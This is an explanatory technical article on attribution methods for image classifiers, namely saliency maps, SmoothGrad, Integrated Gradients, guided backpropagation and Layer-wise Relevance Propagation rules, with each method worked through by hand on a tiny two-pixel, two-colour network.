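# Saliency maps, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and importance scores for filters and colours

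## What an attribution is, and a small network to compute it on

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one number for each class it knows, such as "bird" or "burnt forest". It computes those numbers through millions of multiplications and additions, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly off that arithmetic. An attribution method takes one output of a trained model and produces an *attribution*, which is a set of numbers measuring how much each input value mattered to that output. For a classifier, the output is usually the *class score*, or logit, which is the network's number for one class before conversion to a probability. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task as decomposing a single prediction into contributions from its features.

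Attributions have many names. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several, including sensitivity map, feature relevance and feature contribution, and treats them as names for one family of methods. The family includes the saliency map, which comes from the slope of the class score at each pixel, and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it up layer by layer. Both depend on how the network computes its score.

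### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is a stack of grids of numbers, and each grid is called an *input channel*. A colour photograph has three channels, one each for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values.

A convolutional network processes this stack with *convolutional filters*, small sets of weights that training adjusts until the network classifies its example images well. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses a filter five pixels wide, five high and three channels deep, which makes 75 weights. At each position on the image, the network multiplies those weights by the 75 input values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias, which gives one number. Sliding the filter across the whole photograph gives a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, the filter's *feature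 map*, so six filters give six feature maps.

A filter spans every input channel. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, describes the operation as computing a separate result for each channel and then summing the results. After that sum, the red channel's contribution is no longer separate from the others, so the importance of a colour takes some work to recover.

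The filters' outputs pass through the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and attribution would be easy because we could multiply each input value by its overall weight. With ReLU, an input value can matter a great deal in one image and not at all in another. Pooling then shrinks a feature map by replacing each small block of numbers with its largest value or its average, and has no weights to learn. More filters and pooling usually follow, and a last layer turns the result into the class scores.

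Another quantity that comes up constantly is the *gradient* of the class score. If we raise a single input value very slightly and hold everything else fixed, the class score changes at some rate, which can be positive, negative or zero. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the input values. Backpropagation, a standard algorithm, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

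Li and colleagues write that convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and that transformers, a different architecture, took over from 2021. But convolutional networks are still used, particularly in the sciences. Popp, Dickinson and colleagues (2026), in *Star-forming clump detection in nearby galaxies using Faster R-CNN*, built one to find giant clumps of young stars.

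### "Filter" and "colour"

The galaxy network's vocabulary can also be confusing, because "filter" can mean either a set of weights or an optical filter, such as a piece of coloured glass, that passes only a certain range of wavelengths. The network's input is six images of each galaxy, which the telescope cameras took through different optical filters. Astronomers label these u, g, r, i, z and y, so "the u filter" could mean either the optical filter or the weights applied to the u image. Popp and colleagues started from an existing network whose first layer had weights for only three input channels, and had to supply weights for the other three. They copied the g channel's weights to the u channel, and the i channel's weights to the z and y channels.

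From here on, "filter" means the learned weights. An input channel recorded through an optical filter is a *spectral band*, or just a band.

"Colour" also has two meanings. In everyday image processing it means a channel, such as red. In astronomy it means the difference in brightness between two bands. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey's *The Definition of Color in Astronomy* gives the example of a star with "a g-r color of 1.3". Brightness here is measured in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which larger numbers mean fainter objects and each step of one is a factor of about 2.51, so this star is roughly 3.3 times fainter in g than in r. Because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, an astronomer's colour expresses a ratio of two fluxes, as the University of Washington's *Background Information* points out, and a galaxy that astronomers call blue may not look blue. Below, "colour"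 means a channel unless the text says otherwise. An astronomer's colour has no grid of its own in the input, so an attribution method doesn't score it directly.

### Sensitivity and contribution

"How much did this value matter?" combines two questions. *Sensitivity* is how the score would change if the value changed slightly, and *contribution* is the share of the score that came from the value.

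*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses an investment example to separate how strongly a model's output responds to an input from how much of the output that input contributes. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the model predicts $115,000. An extra dollar adds $10 to the prediction if it goes into the second investment, but only $1.05 if it goes into the first. However, the first investment contributes $105,000 of the predicted capital, and the second only $10,000. The second therefore ranks higher by response and the first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

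In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) phrase the sensitivity question for a car detector as "what makes this image more/less a car?" and the contribution question as "what makes this image a car?" Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, note that sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while contribution has units of output. They consider the two equally valuable but use "attribution" only for contribution. Using the word for both is more convenient when comparing saliency maps with LRP.

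Their example is the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at X₁ = X₂ = 0, where the output is 1. The slope is 1 with respect to X₁ and 0 with respect to X₂, so the output is more sensitive to X₁. But the sine term is 0 and the cosine term is 1, so by their interpretation X₂ contributes more to the output.

I think the second half of that is less secure than it looks.

If we measure the contribution of X₂ by setting it to zero, nothing changes, because it is already zero, and X₂ gets no credit. The credit in the example goes to a separate term of a formula, but a trained network can rarely be split into one term per input. Measuring a contribution normally requires a *baseline*, a reference value that represents the input being missing. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices, including all zeros, the average over the data, and a blurred copy of the image.

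### The attribution as a table

An attribution for an image is a three-way table R(channel, row, column) with the same shape as the input. It has one entry for each input value, so the small photograph above would have 3,072 entries. That is too many to read one by one, but we can add them up in two simple ways. Adding over the channels gives one number per pixel, which makes a *heatmap*. Adding over all the positions gives one number per channel, called a channel score.

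Neither sum preserves which channels mattered where. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, 2026) illustrates this with the painted bunting, a bird with a red belly, a green back and a blue head. A heatmap can show that the bird mattered, and channel scores can show that all three colours did, but neither shows that red mattered at the belly and blue at the head. Multiplying the heatmap by the channel scores does not recover this, because the product has the same mix of channels at every position. The paper's satellite example has the same structure, with water, forest and built-up land each standing out in a different band. A band can be decisive in one small region and still have a low overall score.

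### The example network

A network with two pixels, two colours and two filters is small enough to compute by hand. The pixels have (red, green) values of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Filter A computes red minus green, and filter B computes green. A ReLU follows each filter, and neither filter has a bias. The class score is 2 times the sum of A's feature map plus 1 times the sum of B's.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
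|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 3 | |
| Green | 2 | 1 | |
| Red minus green | −1 | 2 | |
| Filter A after ReLU | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Filter B after ReLU | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The score is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7.

Both filters are one pixel wide and one pixel high. Dive into Deep Learning describes such a 1×1 filter as a weighted sum of the channels at a single pixel, with the same weights at every pixel. Filter A has weights +1 for red and −1 for green, which makes it a simple example of the "opposing colors" that Li and colleagues say first-layer filters often learn. Summing each feature map is a simple kind of pooling. Because there are no biases, a black image scores 0, and the score of 7 comes entirely from the four input values.

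### Taking a colour away

The most direct way to measure a contribution is *ablation*, which means replacing an input channel with a baseline and seeing how the class score changes. If we set red to zero at both pixels, red minus green is −2 and −1, so filter A's feature map is all zeros. Filter B is unaffected, and the score falls from 7 to 3.

With green set to zero instead, filter B outputs nothing, but filter A now outputs 1 and 3, so the score rises to 2 × 4 = 8. Ancona and colleagues observed this kind of rise in real networks when they blanked out inputs that counted against a class. Here, green counts both for and against the class. It adds 3 points through filter B and removes 4 through filter A, and ablation measures only the net effect.

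Researchers run the same procedure on full-size networks. *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision* (2026) sets one channel at a time to zero in a network that predicts air pollution in Italy. *From Bands to Depth* (2026) replaces one band at a time with its mean in a network that estimates water depth from Sentinel-2 satellite images. Both measure the change in the network's error, which requires a known right answer. A negative result in the pollution study means that the predictions got slightly better without the channel, possibly because the channel was noisy or redundant. The rise from 7 to 8 can't be interpreted this way, because a higher class score is an improvement only if the image belongs to the class.

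The choice between zero and the mean as a baseline matters even in the example network. Red averages 2 over the two pixels and green averages 1.5. Replacing red with its mean lowers the score to 5, and replacing green with its mean lowers it to 6. Green's contribution therefore changes from −1 with a baseline of zero to +1 with the mean.

Sensitivity and contribution can differ for the same value. The score is sensitive to the green value of pixel 1, because raising it from 2 to 2.1 raises the score from 7 to 7.1, a slope of 1. But ablating the value, by setting it to zero, leaves the score at 7. Filter B loses 2, but filter A switches on at that pixel with a value of 1, which the last layer doubles.

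With whole colours and a baseline of zero, ablation attributes 4 to red and −1 to green, a total of 3, but removing both colours together takes away the full score of 7. The total is 4 short because the effect of removing one colour depends on whether the other is still there. Removing them one after the other accounts for the full score, but each colour's share then depends on the order.

| Order of removal | Red's share | Green's share | Total |
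|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then green | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Green, then red | 8 | −1 | 7 |

Red's share of the 7 could be 4, 8 or something in between, and the network's arithmetic does not determine which. A more careful way of dividing the output cannot entirely remove this ambiguity. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared, including LRP and single-value ablation, can match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. One number per input value is not enough to describe how the values interact. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that every attribution method rests on assumptions of this sort, which its users should state.

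## Saliency from the gradient of the class score

A single backward pass gives the slope of the class score with respect to every input value, whereas ablating the values one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these slopes to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score. They had trained their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet to tell 1,000 classes apart.

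### The saliency map

Their method has four steps.

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Run one backward pass from that class score to get its gradient at every input value.
3. Drop the signs.
4. At each pixel, keep the largest value across the colour channels.

With S for the class score and x for the input, the map is

M(row, column) = max over channels of |∂S/∂x(channel, row, column)|

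In the example network, filter A is off at pixel 1 because red minus green is −1 there. Only filter B responds to a small change, so the gradient is 0 for red and 1 for green. At pixel 2 both filters are on. A small increase in red raises A's output by the same amount, and the last layer doubles it, so the gradient for red is 2. Raising green lowers A's output and raises B's, so the gradient for green is −2 + 1 = −1. The gradients (0, 1) and (2, −1) give a saliency of 1 at pixel 1 and 2 at pixel 2.

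The map no longer shows that the 2 came from red, or that more green would help the class at pixel 1 and hurt it at pixel 2. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because taking the absolute value removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. But the sign can be hard to use in photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a ball, which would have a negative gradient if it is dark on a bright background and a positive one if it is white on a dark one. They got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, but consider the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data.

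### Class score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the class score before softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. They explained this choice when describing a related technique, which generates an image that maximises the output for a class. The probability of a class can rise because the scores of the other classes fall, and they wanted the result to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear.

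Using the class score also avoids a numerical problem, because gradients taken through softmax can nearly vanish when the network is confident. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying from several kinds of data when some are missing, uses the class score for this reason. Suppose the example network had a second class whose score was always 0. The probability of the first class would be about 0.9991, and its gradient would be the gradient of the score multiplied by about 0.0009. Every entry would shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of pixels within this image would not change, but the gradients would no longer be comparable with those from an image that the network was less sure about.

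*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises a serious objection to using the score. Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding any single function of the image to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we add 5 times the red value of pixel 1 to every class score, the saliency map of the example network changes from (1, 2) to (5, 2), but the network classifies every image as before. This proves that score gradients can be arbitrary, though not that training makes them so, and Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look so structured. They hypothesize that the scores implicitly model what images of each class look like. In their experiments, training that improved this implicit model also improved the gradient maps.

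*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice between starting from the class score and starting from the probability as still debated. It proves that for Grad-CAM, a related method that works on feature maps, starting from the probability amounts to subtracting the maps of the other classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also supports starting from the probability to explain why the network chose one class over others. The probability seems the better choice for a question about two easily confused classes, while the class score suits a question about one class alone.

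### What the Taylor argument supports

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, S = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value. There, they argue, the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient of S at x₀

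For the example network, w is (0, 1, 2, −1) and b is 0.

The approximation holds only near the image. At pixel 2, a slope of 2 implies that reducing red from 3 to 0 would lower the score by 6. It lowers the score by only 4, because filter A switches off once red has fallen to the level of green. Red at pixel 1 has a slope of 0, but raising it from 1 to 3 switches filter A on and increases the score from 7 to 9. Removing an object from a photograph is a large change of this kind, so the Taylor argument does not predict its effect.

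Even where the linear model is exact, its weights measure sensitivity, not contribution, as in the investment example. Montavon and colleagues note that squared gradients add up to the squared length of the gradient vector, so these squares decompose the local variation of the score rather than the score itself. In the example network, they add up to 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, which has no particular relation to the score of 7.

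Simonyan and colleagues also describe a large gradient as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most, and they expect these pixels to lie on the object. That expectation is an empirical claim, which they tested, and doesn't follow from the Taylor expansion.

### Locating objects with saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues tested saliency maps on the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which required a box around the object. Their network had been trained only on class labels. For each image, they took the pixels with the top 5% of saliency values as samples of the object and those with the bottom 30% as samples of the background. They built a colour model from each set, and the GraphCut segmentation algorithm used the two models to divide the image into object and background. They then drew the box around the largest connected region labelled as object. They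 repeated this for each of the network's five most likely classes.

The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry and 50.0% for the group's own entry from the year before, which used the same dataset. Both of those entries had trained on bounding boxes. Some of the 46.4% probably comes from misclassification, since the correct class was not among the network's five best guesses for 17.7% of the validation images.

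This is decent evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, at least often enough to start a segmentation. It is weaker evidence about the maps themselves, because GraphCut did much of the segmentation. Simonyan and colleagues added it because a saliency map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Even when a map highlights the object, the network could have relied on something else, such as the background.

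### Gradient × input

Multiplying each gradient, which measures sensitivity, by the input value gives an estimate of that input's contribution to the class score. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) described the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero, and found that it substantially improved saliency maps. For the example network, gradient × input is (0, 2) at pixel 1 and (6, −1) at pixel 2. The four values add up to 7, the class score.

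It correctly estimates the effect of ablation for only two of the four values. Setting red to zero at pixel 1 doesn't change the score, and setting green to zero at pixel 2 raises it by 1, both as estimated. But green at pixel 1 gets 2 points although ablating it leaves the score at 7, and red at pixel 2 gets 6 points although ablating it lowers the score by 4.

Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the map depend directly on the pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. They also note that a pixel with a value of zero always gets zero attribution. If black is 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly.

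### Saturation and noise

A feature can be decisive and still have a gradient near zero, because the score has stopped responding to it. This is *saturation*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a case with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), so f(0) = 0 and f(2) = 1, but the slope at x = 2 is 0

The input accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1, and both the saliency map and gradient × input give it nothing.

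Shrikumar and colleagues saw what looks like the same fault in a convolutional network they had trained to recognise artificial DNA sequences containing both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plot, gradient × input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, found both patterns. Because they had planted the patterns, they knew what a good attribution should find, which is rarely possible with photographs.

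The other fault is that raw saliency maps of photographs are noisy, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. When they moved an image a very short way in a random direction, the slopes at a single pixel changed considerably, even though the start and end looked identical and the network classified every step correctly. Similarly, in the example network, raising red at pixel 1 from 1.99 to 2.01 changes the gradient there from (0, 1) to (2, −1) but raises the score by only 0.02.

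Smilkov and colleagues allow that the scattered pixels that make a saliency map look noisy may be central to the network's decision. If so, a cleaner map would be less accurate.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, *SmoothGrad*, is to add random noise to the image many times and average the resulting gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum over k = 1, …, n of ∂S/∂x at x + εₖ

Each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of the pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples.

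With a σ of 0.5 in the example network, red exceeds green at pixel 1 in about 8% of the noisy copies. The averaged slope for red is then about 0.16 instead of 0, because filter A is not far from switching on.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. Many implementations average the absolute values instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed score.

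Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye on about 200 images and found them more coherent than raw gradients or Integrated Gradients. They had no ground truth to compare with. SmoothGrad also does little to reduce saturation. For the function above at x = 2, noise with a σ of 0.4 raises the average slope from 0 to only about 0.006, because hardly any noisy copies reach the region where the function still rises.

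### Integrated Gradients

*Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

In the saturated case, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2, and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

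The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called *completeness*, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point of the path, the rate at which the score changes is the sum over all inputs of slope times distance, and adding up these rates from start to end gives the total change. In practice, computers approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring this sum within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking the total of the attributions against the difference in scores.

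They also used the method to find a flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, because the network did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

For the example network with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients equals gradient × input. The path from black to the image passes through dimmer copies of the image. At half brightness the pixels are (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), red minus green is −0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, and the same filters are on as at full brightness. The gradient is the same all along the path, so its average equals the gradient at the image.

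Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove this for every network in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number, such as ReLU networks without biases. The example network is not linear, yet its attributions add up to 7, so Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient × input satisfies completeness only when the model is linear is too narrow. Most real networks have biases, as the saturated function does, and for these the two methods differ. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases from several networks and report that accuracy fell surprisingly little.

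The equality also depends on the black baseline. If the baseline is instead the channel means (red 2 and green 1.5 at both pixels), the baseline score is 5 and the attributions must add up to 2.

| | Pixel 1, red | Pixel 1, green | Pixel 2, red | Pixel 2, green | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients from black | 0 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients from the means | −0.67 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

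Green at pixel 2 counts against the class when compared with no green, but for the class when compared with the average amount, because its value of 1 is below the average of 1.5.

Completeness also leaves open how to divide the total, because integrating the gradient along any path from the baseline to the image gives attributions with the same sum. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because, among single paths, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But they also mention a method that averages over many paths and satisfies the same requirements. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients from zero gives all the credit to x₁, while the averaging method gives each input half. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*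 (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It derives the method from several other sets of requirements, so the case for Integrated Gradients depends on how well the chosen set can be justified.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Two older methods change the backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used *deconvolution* to see which pattern in an image had caused a given activation. The method starts from that activation and works back to the pixels. It undoes pooling by putting values back where the maxima were, applies a ReLU to the backward signal, and then applies the filters in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in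 *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the ReLU steps of deconvolution and ordinary backpropagation and named the result *guided backpropagation*.

| Method | A ReLU passes the backward signal on if |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | its input in the forward pass was positive |
| Deconvolution | the backward signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive |

In the example network, the ReLUs receive the last layer's weights, 2 and 1, as signals from the class score. Both are positive, so deconvolution passes them on everywhere and gives (2, −1) at both pixels, whatever the image. Springenberg and colleagues likewise observe that deconvolution does not depend on the image in networks without max-pooling. Their own network had no max-pooling, and for its higher layers deconvolution failed to produce recognisable structure, while guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures.

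Guided backpropagation gives (0, 1) and (2, −1) here, the same as the gradient. The two methods differ for a class whose last-layer weight on filter A is −2. The gradient at pixel 2 would then be (−2, 3), but guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal and gives (0, 1), so filter A's evidence against the class disappears. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. Sarpong and Commey recount that the method's maps look much the same after random numbers replace the network's weights, so their sharpness is a poor guide to their accuracy.

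### Gradient methods in 2025 and 2026

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are still in regular use, often as baselines for new methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares its method with Simonyan and colleagues' original gradient map, SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients from a black image. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses the same three, but sums the absolute gradients over the colour channels, whereas the original map keeps the largest. In that paper, the plain gradient needs one backward pass per image and the other two need 50 each. Neither paper lists guided backpropagation among its gradient methods.

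Sarpong and Commey call Integrated Gradients the most widely used path method, and new variants still appear, such as the one in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). Other work changes the network instead of the attribution method. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines smoothed feature maps with adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, and studies how this affects the stability of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

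The plain gradient also has its own uses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still teaches it but warns that the maps tend to be noisy. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient maps as useful for quick inspection and debugging. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the gradient and SmoothGrad to check its LRP results. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applies the approach to language models, where the inputs are pieces of text instead of pixels.

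## How Layer-wise Relevance Propagation distributes a score

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divides up the class score itself, whereas gradient × input estimates contributions from a slope. LRP divides the score first among the units of the last layer, then among the units that fed them, and so on down to the pixels. A *unit* is a single number that the network computes on the way to the score, such as one cell of a feature map, and its share of the score is its *relevance*. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They wanted positive relevance to mean evidence for the class, negative relevance to mean evidence against it, and the relevances of all the input values to add up to the score.

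### The basic rule

Suppose that unit j receives values xᵢ from the layer below, with weights wᵢⱼ and a bias bⱼ. Before the ReLU, it computes

zⱼ = x₁w₁ⱼ + x₂w₂ⱼ + … + bⱼ

The product xᵢwᵢⱼ is input i's contribution to unit j. The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides the unit's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions. Each input then adds up what it receives from all the units it feeds:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

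In the example network, we start with the score of 7. Weighted by the last layer, filter A's outputs at the two pixels contribute 0 and 4 to the score, and filter B's contribute 2 and 1. These four contributions are the relevances of the filters' outputs.

Filter B's only input is green, so green receives all of its relevance, 2 and 1. Filter A's output of 2 at pixel 2 is the sum of 3 from red and −1 from green. Red therefore gets 3/2 of A's relevance of 4, which is 6, and green gets −1/2 of it, which is −2.

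| Relevance | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Filter B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Red | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The total is 7 at both the filters and the colours. This is called *conservation*, and it holds here because the fractions each unit passes down add up to 1.

Conservation alone does not make an attribution sensible. Bach and colleagues point out that we could also divide relevance by the absolute size of each contribution. Filter A's relevance of 4 would then split into 3 for red and 1 for green. The total would still be 4, but green would seem to support a filter whose output it lowered. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy rather than as one algorithm.

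One test of the idea used an artificial task with a known answer. A classifier learned to separate image tiles that contained a polygon from tiles that were empty or held only circles. In the heatmap, pixels near polygons were positive, pixels near circles were weakly negative, and pixels far from any shape were close to zero, although the training labels did not include the shapes' positions. The classifier was an older design rather than a neural network, and a Taylor approximation was used for its top layer, so the result supports the general idea more than any particular formula.

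### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The relevances in the table equal gradient × input for this image. The two are always equal in ReLU networks without biases, and we can prove this by working from the top layer down.

Write aⱼ for a unit's output after the ReLU and S for the class score. Suppose that in some layer every unit has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ. This is true of the class score itself, whose gradient with respect to itself is 1. If a unit is active, the ReLU leaves its value unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ and Rⱼ/zⱼ = ∂S/∂aⱼ. Substituting this into LRP-0 gives

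Rᵢ = xᵢ × Σ over active j of wᵢⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

The last step applies the chain rule. Inactive units contribute nothing to either calculation, because they have no relevance to pass down and the ReLU blocks their gradient. The same property therefore holds for the layer below and for every layer down to the pixels.

Biases break conservation, but the equality still holds as long as zⱼ includes them. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence for LRP-ε, a variant that adds a constant ε to the denominator. Strictly, the equivalence holds for LRP-ε only in the limit as ε goes to zero.

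LRP-0 is therefore unstable in the same way as gradients. When red at pixel 1 rises from 1.99 to 2.01 and switches filter A on, red's relevance at that pixel jumps from 0 to 4.02. Green's drops from 2 to −2, which almost cancels the jump and leaves the score only 0.02 higher. In a deep network, any image is close to thousands of points where a filter switches on or off. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers. The other LRP rules exist mostly to avoid this noise.

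### The other rules

LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Without ε, a unit whose large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel can assign enormous relevances of both signs to its inputs. Adding ε also removes some relevance, and units with weak outputs lose the largest fraction. With ε = 1 in the first layer of the example network, units with an output of 2 pass on two thirds of their relevance, and the unit with an output of 1 passes on half. Red ends up with 4 and green with 0.5, so 4.5 of the 7 is left. An ε of 1 is very large for such small outputs; Samek and colleagues used 0.001 in one of their models. They consider some loss useful because it removes weak or contradictory evidence from the map.

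LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive weights. With w⁺ for the positive part of a weight (w if it is positive, otherwise 0), the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

The denominator includes the bias, treated as a weight on an input of 1. With γ = 1, filter A's contributions at pixel 2 become 6 and −1, so red gets 4.8 of the filter's relevance and green gets −0.8. In the switching example above, red's relevance rises only from 0 to about 0.04. The rule conserves relevance and retains some negative evidence, but someone has to choose γ.

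LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately. Writing zᵢⱼ for xᵢwᵢⱼ, with plus and minus signs for its positive and negative parts, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ for their sums, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, where α − β = 1

With α = 2 and β = 1, filter A's relevance of 4 becomes 8 for red and −4 for green. Filter B has no negative contributions, so the second fraction is 0/0. Treating it as zero would double B's relevance and raise the total to 10. To conserve relevance, an implementation has to handle units like B separately, for instance by dividing exactly Rⱼ among the positive contributions.

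Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign from β in later papers. In their notation, setting α = β = ½ divides A's relevance into 2 for red and 2 for green, which counts evidence against the filter as evidence for it.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, also called *z-plus*. Only inputs that raised a unit's output receive relevance from it. For filter A, only red receives relevance, with a value of 4. The rule has no constant to tune, and if the score is positive, every relevance is zero or positive. But it can't show evidence against a class, and over many layers the maps for different classes converge (discussed in the next section). LRP-γ approaches this rule as γ grows, if no inputs are negative.

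The last rule is for the pixels. Preprocessing often subtracts a mean from the image, so pixel values can be negative, and the γ and αβ rules assume positive inputs. The *bounded-input rule*, or zᴮ, instead uses the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value hᵢ that an input can take:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ

If values in the example network can run from 0 to 3, filter A's two numerators at pixel 2 are 3 for red and −1 + 3 = 2 for green, so red gets 2.4 and green gets 1.6. Green's share is positive because its value of 1 is low for that range, and a higher value would have reduced A's output. The shares therefore depend on the permitted range, and if values could go up to 4, each colour would get 2.

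Here are the colour totals for each rule. The rules apply only to the first layer, and the filters' relevances stay at 4 and 3.

| Rule in the first layer | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 7 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| z-plus | 4 | 3 | 7 |
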